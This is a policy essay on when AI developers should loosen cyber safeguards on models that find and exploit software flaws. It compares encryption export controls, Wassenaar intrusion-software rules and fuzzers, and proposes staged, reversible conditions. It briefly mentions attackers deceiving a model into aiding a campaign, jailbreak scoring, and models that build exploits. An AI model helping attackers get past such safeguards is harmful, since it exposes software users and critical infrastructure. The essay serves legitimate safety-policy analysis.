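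The calculation also covers only one model, but developers keep releasing new ones. Suppose that every seven months a stronger closed model reveals another 1,000 flaws, just as an open-weight model catches up with the previous one. The number of unrepaired flaws each time attackers catch up would settle at about 420 with fast repair, but climb towards 2,000 with slow repair, twice as many as any single model revealed.

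## Encryption, intrusion software and fuzzers: how earlier restrictions and fears ended

Governments and engineers have argued before about dual-use security tools that were likely to spread anyway. The United States restricted exports of strong encryption until 2000. In 2013, 41 countries agreed to require export licences for some hacking tools, and in 2017 they narrowed the requirement. Fuzzers, which look for flaws by feeding software random input, raised fears of more attacks but stayed freely available. None of the reasons given for these decisions was that software had become more secure.

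### Strong encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. An attacker can try every possible key, but this takes longer when the key has more bits. The US government treated strong encryption as a munition because it could stop American intelligence agencies from reading foreign messages. Before 1996, according to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*, the State Department's arms rules covered exports of products with keys longer than 40 bits. In late 1996, President Clinton moved non-military encryption to the Commerce Department. Companies could then export products with keys of up to 56 bits if they submitted a plan to develop "recovery" features, which would let police with legal authority unlock messages.

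That same year, a National Research Council committee recommended in *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) relaxing the controls progressively but not eliminating them. The committee thought wide use of encryption was inevitable, because controls could slow the spread of products but not of knowledge. It also found that the controls weakened security inside the United States. The law allowed any encryption there, but many software companies weakened their domestic products to suit the export market. Some of that damage outlasted the controls. In 2015, researchers discovered an attack called FREAK, which made browsers and websites fall back on weak keys that programmers had included to satisfy the export rules of the 1990s.

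The committee wanted to keep some controls to "buy time" for intelligence agencies to adapt and to let the government study the effects of each relaxation before making the next. For the time being, it wanted companies to be able to export DES, a government standard with a 56-bit key, easily. A single workstation had already broken a 40-bit key in about a week. A 56-bit key has 2^16, or 65,536, times as many possibilities, so the same machine would have needed about 1,250 years. The committee expected DES to be good enough for most purposes for another decade, but in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours. The committee's advice to raise the threshold periodically held up better than its forecast.

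By then, foreign companies were selling products with stronger encryption than DES. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) lists 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, 22% more than in December 1997. At least 167 used strong algorithms, and on average the foreign products were about as good as American ones. An industry group, Americans for Computer Privacy, paid for part of the survey, and a count of products doesn't show how many people used them. But the survey also describes Brokat, a German company that offered banks stronger encryption than they could get in American browsers and won half of the European internet banking market.

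In September 1999, the government agreed to loosen export controls on encryption. The White House's *Administration Announces New Approach to Encryption* (1999) kept three safeguards: a technical review before a product first went on sale, reports after export, and the power to review sales to foreign governments and armed forces. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) put this into effect on January 14, 2000. After a review, companies could sell encryption of any strength to private customers abroad, and widely available retail products to governments as well. Programmers who published source code without charging for its commercial use needed no review and only had to send the government a copy or a web address. Embargoes on seven countries remained.

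In *Preserving America's Privacy and Security in the Next Century*, Cohen, Reno and colleagues (1999) gave the president their reasons for relaxing controls on encryption. Electronic commerce needed strong encryption, foreign products were improving, and American companies feared losing customers. Computers had not become safer. The report described open networks as a growing danger and encryption as part of the remedy, so insecurity was another reason to relax the controls. Cohen, Reno and colleagues also asked Congress to fund new technical tools for intelligence agencies and a centre to help police with encrypted evidence, because the agencies and police would lose access to some messages.

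Encryption chiefly protects people. Criminals can hide messages with it, but it can't help them break into a bank, as an AI model that writes exploits can. Tools for breaking encryption are more like such a model, and the US government treated them more strictly than encryption. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001), from October 2000 companies could export encryption to any customer in the European Union and eight other countries as soon as they notified the government, but they still needed a licence to export these "cryptanalytic" tools, even to close allies. AI developers draw a similar line when they let anyone ask for help installing a patch but reserve exploit writing for verified users.

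Encryption exports were also hard to undo. Once a company had sold a program abroad, the US government could not weaken the copies already in use by changing its policy. A hosted AI model stays on the developer's servers, so the developer can relax a filter for a month, watch what users do, and restore the filter if attackers take advantage. Such a trial is less risky than relaxing the encryption rules was, but it isn't completely reversible, because an attacker who gets a working exploit during that month will keep it.

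### The foreign availability test

US export law has a formal procedure for deciding whether a control has become pointless because buyers can get the product elsewhere. The procedure is set out in *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*, from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, and applies to items that the government controls for national security reasons. Anyone can request an assessment by submitting evidence, such as foreign catalogues, sales receipts or a laboratory comparison of two products. The Bureau gathers more evidence from industry, other departments and the intelligence agencies, then makes a recommendation to the Secretary of Commerce, who decides. The evidence has to meet four criteria, and each has a rough equivalent for AI safeguards.

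| Criterion | What the evidence must show about an export | Equivalent question about an AI model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Available in fact | The country makes the item or can get it from another country | Can attackers get another model that will do this work? |
| Foreign source | The supplier is outside US jurisdiction | Does the other model come from a different developer? |
| Sufficient quantity | There is enough of the item to make the US control ineffective | Can attackers get enough computing power to run it? |
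| Comparable quality | The item is alike in function, performance, service life and other key characteristics | Is it about as good at the particular task, such as writing exploits? |

For countries under the strictest controls, a quantity is sufficient if it meets their military needs. An item doesn't normally count as available to other countries if they can get it only with a licence from a government that cooperates with the US controls.

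If the Secretary finds that an item meets all four criteria, the department removes the national security control, along with similar controls on less advanced versions. The president can keep the control for six months by deciding that removing it would harm national security, and the government must use that time to negotiate with the supplying countries to cut off the supply. The president can extend this period by up to a year after certifying to Congress that the talks are making progress, but the control ends if they fail. The regulations were still in place in June 2026, but their legal force is uncertain because they cite a 1979 law that Congress mostly repealed in 2018.

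*Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (Clinton, 1996) exempted encryption from this test on the grounds that exports could do harm even where comparable foreign products existed, and that the government could not argue the facts in public without revealing secrets. The Secretary of Commerce could consider foreign products but did not have to, so the 805 products that Hoffman and colleagues counted put pressure on the government without legally obliging it to act.

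Clinton's first reason was stronger than it may look. The National Research Council noted that foreign customers kept buying American software with weak encryption for its other features. A control can therefore have an effect even when a substitute exists, as long as most people don't switch. Similarly, the Chinese group that deceived Claude in 2025 chose a restricted model even though open-weight ones were freely available.

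The criteria would weaken some arguments for relaxing AI safeguards. Under the second criterion, a developer could not cite its own earlier release, as Anthropic could with Opus 5. Anthropic responded to the export controls on Fable 5 by showing that weaker models could find the same flaws. China's Kimi K2.7 would have counted as evidence under this criterion, but Anthropic's own Opus 4.8 would not. Quality also has to be judged task by task, since open-weight models have come closer to the leading models at finding flaws than at exploiting them. The quantity criterion matters for large models that need data-centre hardware, even though software itself costs almost nothing to copy.

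As with the jailbreak score for Log4Shell, meeting all four criteria would show only that a restriction no longer achieves much, not that attacks have become less harmful.

### Intrusion software

After the Arab Spring uprisings began in late 2010, activists found that repressive governments were spying on dissidents with software from Western companies. Hinck (2018), in *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*, explains that Britain and France responded through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls. In 2013 they persuaded the other members to add tools related to "intrusion software" to the control list. The Arrangement is voluntary, and each member writes its own rules. Companies must apply to their government for a licence to export a controlled item.

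The members defined intrusion software as software that evades monitoring or defeats a computer's protections, and either takes data or makes a program carry out someone else's instructions. They controlled the systems that operate or communicate with this software and the technical knowledge needed to develop it, but not the software itself. Their intended targets were companies that sell spying kits to police forces and intelligence agencies. But a researcher who tells a foreign software maker how an attacker could exploit its product also passes on this kind of knowledge.

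In 2015 the US Commerce Department proposed rules to implement the Wassenaar Arrangement's controls on intrusion software. The rules would have required licences for commercial penetration testing products, and possibly for sending any exploit abroad or showing one to a foreign national. Security companies, independent researchers and digital rights groups objected so strongly that the department withdrew the proposal. In 2016 the United States asked the other Wassenaar members for narrower wording but failed to get it.

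Katie Moussouris, a security researcher who joined the US delegation as a technical expert, told CyberScoop in *The Wassenaar Arrangement's latest language is making security researchers very happy* that even a paper describing an intrusion technique would have needed a licence. Her best example of the harm to defenders was WannaCry, malicious software that spread around the world in May 2017 and locked people's files. Defenders in many countries had to exchange samples and analysis immediately. She wrote in The Hill's *Serious progress made on the Wassenaar Arrangement for global cybersecurity* that licensing could have delayed such a response by days or weeks. She did not name anyone it had delayed, although the other members had already adopted the controls. But she said that uncertainty about the rules had led researchers to censor themselves, even in the United States, where the controls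 were not yet in force.

In December 2017 the members agreed to narrow the controls. They exempted technical knowledge shared to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an attack, as well as tools that install updates with the owner's permission. The controls had broadly covered software that operates or communicates with intrusion software, and the members changed this wording to refer to software designed for "command and control" of it. Symantec, a security company, welcomed the changes but still thought the definition of intrusion software was much too broad.

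The members narrowed the rules because the rules hindered defenders. Software had not become safe in the four years since 2013. WannaCry spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier, which again showed that many computers remain unprotected after a fix is released.

Of the three precedents, this one is the most like AI cyber filters, because both restrict attack tools and hinder people responding to attacks. Hugging Face's investigators had the problem Moussouris feared when commercial models refused to analyse the records of the break-in at the company. Her solution has a weakness, however. She told CyberScoop that arms control specialists frown on exemptions based on the user's intent because they think these are too easy to get around. This weakness is worse for AI filters, because an exporter who lies about a product's purpose risks prosecution, while someone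 who lies to a chatbot usually risks only losing an account and may never have given a real name.

When the United States adopted the narrowed controls in October 2021, it created an exception that lets companies export the tools to most destinations without a licence (Federal Register, 2021). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022) says this covers banks, insurers and hospitals in any country that is not under embargo. Exports to government buyers in many countries still need a licence. So do exports to some private buyers in countries such as China, unless the buyer is disclosing a vulnerability or responding to an attack. The exception never applies if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the tool on a system without its owner's permission.

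OpenAI's and Anthropic's verified access programmes use the same two criteria, the purpose of the work and the identity of the user. A developer can see what a verified user does with a hosted model and withdraw access if the stated purpose turns out to be false, whereas a government that has licensed a hacking tool usually can't see how its new owner uses it. The Wassenaar case supports exemptions for defenders but not the removal of restrictions on attack tools for everyone, because the members kept the licence requirement for the spying kits that had originally worried them.

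### Fuzzers

Barton Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, had the idea for fuzzing when a thunderstorm put noise on his telephone connection to a computer and the stray characters made programs crash. He, Lars Fredriksen and Bryan So then fed random characters to standard programs on purpose. Their paper, *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (1990), reported that they crashed between a quarter and a third of the programs on every version of the Unix operating system they tested.

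Modern fuzzers are less random than early ones. AFL, which Michał Zalewski released in 2013, starts with a valid input, such as an ordinary image file, and makes small random changes to it. If a changed file makes the program run code that no earlier file had reached, AFL keeps that file and changes it further. It can repeat this millions of times and save every input that causes a crash. An engineer then has to work out whether each crash comes from a harmless mistake or a flaw that an attacker could use.

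Carlini and colleagues recall that when fuzzers were first used on a large scale, people feared that attackers would find flaws faster, and attackers did. But defenders could run the same tools, and some had far more computers to run them on. In 2016 Google launched OSS-Fuzz, which continuously fuzzes open-source projects for free. It privately sends maintainers each crash and the input that caused it, checks whether their fix works, and publishes the report once the fix is out or 90 days have passed. By August 2023, according to Google, it had helped maintainers find and fix more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in 1,000 projects.

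Fuzzers became routine because defenders used them, and software improved as a result, without anyone having to lift a restriction. The proposal to wait for safer software before widening access to AI models would reverse this order. The fuzzer case is the best historical argument for giving defenders flaw-finding tools early. It doesn't show that free access was harmless, since attackers also found more flaws and there is no record of what would have happened if only defenders had had fuzzers at first.

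The benefit of fuzzing also depended on developers fixing the bugs it found. In *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* (2021), Zhen Yu Ding and Claire Le Goues studied 23,907 bugs in 316 projects and found that developers often patched them quickly. Maintainers had patched only one in eight of Anthropic's open-source reports by November. One likely reason is that projects usually choose to join OSS-Fuzz and receive a file that reproduces each crash, while many of Anthropic's reports were unsolicited and went to maintainers who already had too much work. In that case, a model that finds flaws will help defenders as much as fuzzers did only if maintainers can handle its reports.

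Ding and Le Goues also found that the number of new bugs in a project often stayed low for a while and then jumped, so a fuzzer that was finding few bugs was poor evidence that a program had no flaws left. Later tests of AI models gave further evidence of this. Carlini and colleagues ran models on about 1,000 projects from the OSS-Fuzz collection, with one run from each of roughly 7,000 places where outside data can enter the programs. They graded the worst crash in each run from 1 to 5, where 5 means an attacker could take complete control of what the program does. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes at levels 1 and 2 and took complete control of ten fully patched programs. Opus 4.6 caused only one crash above level 2.

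Those ten cases are also where the comparison with fuzzers fails. A fuzzer only finds crashes, and turning a crash into an attack used to take a skilled person days or weeks, which limited how much damage attackers could do with the flaws they found. Anthropic's researchers wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) that their main worry about Mythos Preview was its ability to turn flaws into building blocks for an exploit and join them into a complete attack. Anthropic's forecast that defenders will come out ahead, as they did with fuzzers, is based on a tool that could not build attacks.

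A developer can make a hosted model more like a fuzzer by letting it find flaws but not exploit them. Anthropic did roughly this when it let the public use Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 to search source code for flaws while still blocking exploit writing. The history of fuzzers supports that change, especially for projects with enough staff to fix the flaws. It does not support letting everyone write exploits or publishing the weights of a model that can write them.

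## Conditions that would justify relaxing safeguards

American export law states in advance what evidence will end an export control, but AI developers' safety frameworks rarely do the same for safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies' policies by the research non-profit METR, identifies nine recurring elements. These include conditions for halting a model's release or development, but not conditions for lowering safeguards. The clearest existing conditions for lowering safeguards depend on what rival developers do rather than on how secure software has become.

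### What current rules allow

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* contains the most explicit clause on relaxing safeguards. If another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own safeguards in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and stay more protective than the other developer. An internal Safety Advisory Group advises on safeguards, and the company's leadership decides.

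Requiring a developer to stay more protective than its rival is a useful limit when both models are hosted, because two developers who follow the rule cannot keep weakening their safeguards in response to each other. The limit is very weak if the rival has published its weights. Anyone can remove the safeguards from GLM-5.3, for example, so almost any filter on an OpenAI model would be more protective. In that case, the only real limit is OpenAI's own judgement about overall risk.

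OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that the company tightened its controls in August 2026 because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level. A model reaches this level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it would revise the framework. Loosening the controls requires confirmation, even though doubt was enough to tighten them. This difference makes sense because OpenAI can relax an overly strict filter later but cannot undo an exploit.

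The main table of thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI and automated research, but not cyberattacks, which Anthropic addresses in a separate document written to comply with a Californian law. But if Anthropic argues that a model adds little risk because other developers' models are already dangerous, the policy requires it to publish a comparison with its competitors, explain how the comparison affected its decision, and describe its efforts to warn the public. The chief executive and a designated safety officer normally approve such decisions. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must approve too.

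Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if its own contribution is small. This partly solves the problem of two developers each reporting that their release adds almost nothing to the risk. The rule for changing existing safeguards is looser. Anthropic must report noteworthy changes and should make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase the risk.

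Some frameworks account for software security indirectly, in how they define a dangerous model. According to the Frontier Model Forum, one of Meta's thresholds is a model that can find and reliably exploit critical flaws in popular, well-secured software "before defenders can find and patch them". Faster patching could therefore bring the same model below the threshold. Google DeepMind's threshold is uplift that adds expected harm "at severe scale", and expected harm also falls when targets are harder to break into. DeepMind's biological threshold, which METR reproduces, uses a world without generative AI as its baseline. If the cyber threshold does the same, more secure software would reduce the harm attributed to DeepMind's model, even though the availability of a rival's model would not. Neither threshold quantifies how secure software must be, and the Forum notes that companies have not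 agreed on what counts as best practice in security.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to define measurable risk tiers based on a model's capabilities. Developers may add other metrics, which could include a measure of software security, but they do not have to. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which summarises how the company complies with the code, also requires it to record why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might make that reasoning invalid.

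РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* reports that in November OpenAI called for limits on how far AI may surpass people, and for regular reviews of those limits as safety, cyber defence and human abilities improve. The proposal concerns general intelligence, but a developer could write a similar review into its rules for cyber filters.

### Eight conditions

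A sound rule would combine parts of these policies with conditions that no developer has yet adopted.

| Condition | Basis |
| --- | --- |
| The developer names one capability, not a whole model | Anthropic's categories of cyber requests |
| The strongest available model has searched the software | Inference from OpenAI's rules for testing models |
| Someone has estimated how many flaws remain | Inference from Microsoft's and Firefox's repairs |
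| A set share of users has the patches | Inference from the PHP figures |
| Owners have a plan for systems they cannot patch | Inference from wolfSSL and industrial equipment |
| The capability gives attackers little uplift over other tools | Anthropic's jailbreak scale and the export rules |
| Defenders gain more than they would from verified access | Partly from the Frontier Model Forum; the comparison with verified access is an inference |
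| The developer moves in small steps, with a trigger for reversal | Staged release, from the Frontier Model Forum; the trigger is an inference |

A developer should relax safeguards for one capability at a time, because a model that is safe to use for finding flaws may be dangerous when used to exploit them. But the two tasks overlap, because engineers often prove a flaw is real by crashing the program, which can be the first step of an exploit. The developer therefore has to define exactly where the permitted task ends and test whether its classifier can recognise that point.

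A search of the software should use the strongest model with its filters off and the best tools. OpenAI tests its own models this way and treats the result as a minimum estimate of their ability, because better tools may later reveal more. A search that finds nothing is equally provisional, as the HAWK case showed. The strongest model usually belongs to a company that wants to sell it, so a government tester such as AISI would be a better choice to run the search.

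The search should also include an estimate of how many flaws it missed, for instance by capture-recapture. If the models used tend to miss the same flaws, that estimate will be too low. A high estimate is still good evidence that software is insecure, so the estimate is a more reliable basis for refusing to relax safeguards than for relaxing them.

If the rule counts protected users, it has to specify in advance which users to include. Five days after the PHP patch, the share of services with the fix was almost 75% or about 25%, depending on which services one counted. Even a high share can leave many people exposed. If a browser has a billion users, 99% coverage leaves ten million without the patch.

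Some systems will never receive a patch, so requiring every system to be patched would keep every safeguard in place forever. A more realistic condition is that owners disconnect, monitor or replace these systems, and that someone checks that they have. AI developers have no authority over factories or hospitals and may not want their products to depend on those organizations' progress, but governments have more influence. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a set of proposals to governments, pairs duties for developers with public investment in making cyberattacks harder to carry out.

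Uplift is easier to measure. The Frontier Model Forum describes controlled trials in which researchers give some people an AI model and others only existing tools, such as a search engine, and compare their results. If the existing tools include rival models, though, developers can take turns relaxing their safeguards, each citing the other. The rule could reduce this problem by excluding the developer's own models from the comparison, as the foreign availability test would, along with rival models that refuse the same request. It should also require an estimate of total harm, because a release can add little harm even while attacks are becoming more common.

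The benefit to defenders should include only what they gain beyond what verified access gives them. Installed repairs are a better measure of this benefit than flaws found, because Glasswing's backlog shows that a found flaw may stay open for months. Counting repairs leaves out some benefits, such as fewer interruptions to programmers' work, so this condition is too strict for a change that only makes a classifier more accurate.

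The last condition is a staged release, which limits the damage if the other conditions turn out to be wrong. The developer starts with a small group and widens access as its controls prove reliable. It should decide beforehand what would make it restrict access again, such as a drop in the share of attacks that its monitoring catches, or a new model finding many serious flaws in software that had seemed secure.

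Small trials are poor at detecting rare abuse. Suppose a developer opens a capability to 1,000 accounts and sees no attacks. The true share of attackers could still be 0.3%, because at that rate about one in twenty samples of 1,000 accounts would contain no attackers (0.997^1,000 ≈ 0.05). Among a million users, 0.3% is 3,000 attackers. If a trial with 100,000 accounts showed no attacks, the same calculation would give about 30. Both calculations assume that monitoring catches every attack and that attackers do not wait for the trial to end.

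### A browser and an industrial controller

The conditions lead to very different conclusions about safeguards on finding flaws in a well-maintained browser such as Firefox and safeguards on building exploits for the controllers that run factories and power stations.

| Condition | Finding browser flaws | Building exploits for controllers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search by the strongest model | Mozilla has done several rounds | No comparable series of searches |
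| Flaws remaining | Unknown, but each round left fewer and subtler ones | Unknown |
| Users with patches | Probably most, because browsers usually update themselves | Often few, because updates wait for planned shutdowns |
| Systems without patches | Mainly old devices | Much of the equipment in use |
| Uplift for attackers | Small for flaws that other models find | Probably large |
| Extra benefit to defenders | Outside researchers can report flaws to paid engineers | Small, because few people need these exploits |
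| Reversal | Developer restores the filter and Mozilla patches the flaw | Developer restores the filter, but physical damage remains |

An AI developer has good reason to allow searches of Firefox for flaws that other models can already find. Anthropic allows the public to search source code, and Firefox's source code is open to everyone. Searches for flaws that only the newest model can find need more caution, because an attacker could find them before Mozilla does. A developer could give Mozilla each new model first and allow public searches with it once Mozilla has finished a round of repairs. Safeguards would then be relaxed only as software security actually improved. Mozilla would still need to publish an estimate of the flaws that remain, since this can't be inferred from the number of bugs it has fixed.

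Building exploits for industrial controllers fails nearly every condition. Old tests of AI's ability to attack these controllers are unreliable, since Mythos Preview went from failing AISI's industrial simulation to sometimes completing it within a month. Many plants will install any patches late or never. Anthropic classes even security assessments of these controllers and their safety systems as high-risk. Defenders who need to test a power grid can apply for Specialized Access, so opening the capability to everyone would help few additional defenders.

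These examples differ in both task and target, and each affects the risk separately. Letting everyone use AI to write browser exploits would still be too dangerous, because attackers could use them in the days between a patch's release and its installation. Searching for flaws in controllers is also riskier than searching for them in a browser, because a controller flaw found this year may stay exploitable for a decade. A manufacturer can use the same search to make its next controller safer, but it can already do so through verified access.

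### Why published weights are different

A developer that relaxes the filter on a hosted model can restore it for everyone at once and check its records to see who used the capability in the meantime. A developer that publishes the weights can do neither, and because it can't see what users do, it might never learn that an event that should trigger a reversal had occurred.

Suppose a mistaken relaxation causes $1 million of harm a week. If the developer notices after four weeks and restores the filter, the harm totals $4 million. If the developer has published the weights and the model stays useful to attackers for two years, the harm totals $104 million. These figures are invented, but they show why publishing weights needs stronger evidence than relaxing a filter, even when the model and the software are the same.

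The evidence for publishing a model's weights also has to remain valid for longer. Relaxed safeguards on a hosted model only have to be safe until the next review, whereas published weights must be safe for as long as attackers can use them, including with tools and against software that don't exist yet. OpenAI counts publishing weights as a change that can require a new safety review, and says its tests should then include further training of the model. As defenders repair the flaws that newer models find, an old model has fewer left to exploit, but flaws remain in controllers that never get updates.

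Relaxing safeguards on a hosted model is reversible only if nobody steals its weights. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, a number Dario Amodei said was representative of what AI was uncovering across the industry. A developer that opens a dangerous capability to verified users should therefore consider how well it protects the model, as well as how well it checks the users.

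### Who should decide

Developers now decide most of these questions, and they profit from concluding that the conditions have been met. Fewer refusals make a model easier to sell, and some of Anthropic's customers have looked for alternatives partly because of its filters. A company could reach a convenient answer without lying by choosing the easiest software to test, the most generous count of protected users, or a comparison with whichever rival model makes its own look harmless.

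Developers do sometimes make large sacrifices for safety. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by Mowshowitz, describes how Nathan Calvin criticised Anthropic for dropping its earlier commitments to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risks were acceptable. Amodei responded by listing sacrifices the company had made, including delaying Mythos and using strict biology filters. Mowshowitz agrees that these were real sacrifices. They are evidence of good intentions, but outsiders still cannot hold Anthropic to the same choice next time. Commenters on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post about Anthropic's new policy, disagreed over whether such policies had ever meant that a company should delay while its rivals did not.

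Companies can make their decisions easier to check. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, introduces safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a model is safe enough, and requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use and then to release. A developer could write the same kind of argument for each large relaxation and pay an outsider to look for mistakes in it. Anthropic's rules for outside reviewers would suit this purpose, since they require expertise and no financial interest in the company, and ask reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days. Anthropic currently has to commission such a review only when a report covers models that can automate AI research and leaves out important information, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one.

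A US executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework in which developers give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order says it does not create a licensing requirement. That month, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published in October by the legal publication Lawfare, called the result a licensing system in practice. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

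That secrecy is a serious weakness if officials are to judge whether developers may relax safeguards. A developer cannot show that it has met conditions it has never seen, and the public cannot tell whether officials treat companies equally. The framework also concerns new releases, while a developer can change a filter on an existing model at any time. Officials don't earn money from a looser filter, but they are biased toward keeping restrictions, because people may blame them for an attack that follows a relaxation, while hardly anyone will notice a flaw that defenders failed to find because of a restriction.

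Amodei wants legislation to replace informal pressure. According to Mathur, Amodei's proposal would have government agencies or licensed outside organisations test new models, and would let regulators block releases whose risks they found unacceptable. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents the developers, also accepts that developers should not settle the trade-off between risks and benefits without security experts and policymakers.

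It would be reasonable for the evidence for relaxing a safeguard to come from people outside the company that wants the change. Software makers and public security agencies could report on known flaws and installed patches, and an independent tester could run the strongest model. A regulator could then use published conditions to approve or refuse changes to high-risk capabilities. Developers would not need permission to tighten a safeguard or correct a classifier that blocks harmless work, because waiting for approval would prolong the problem. The regulator should also consult the operators of vulnerable equipment. A water utility, for example, knows which of its controllers it can't replace, and its customers would be the first harmed if the regulator made the wrong decision.
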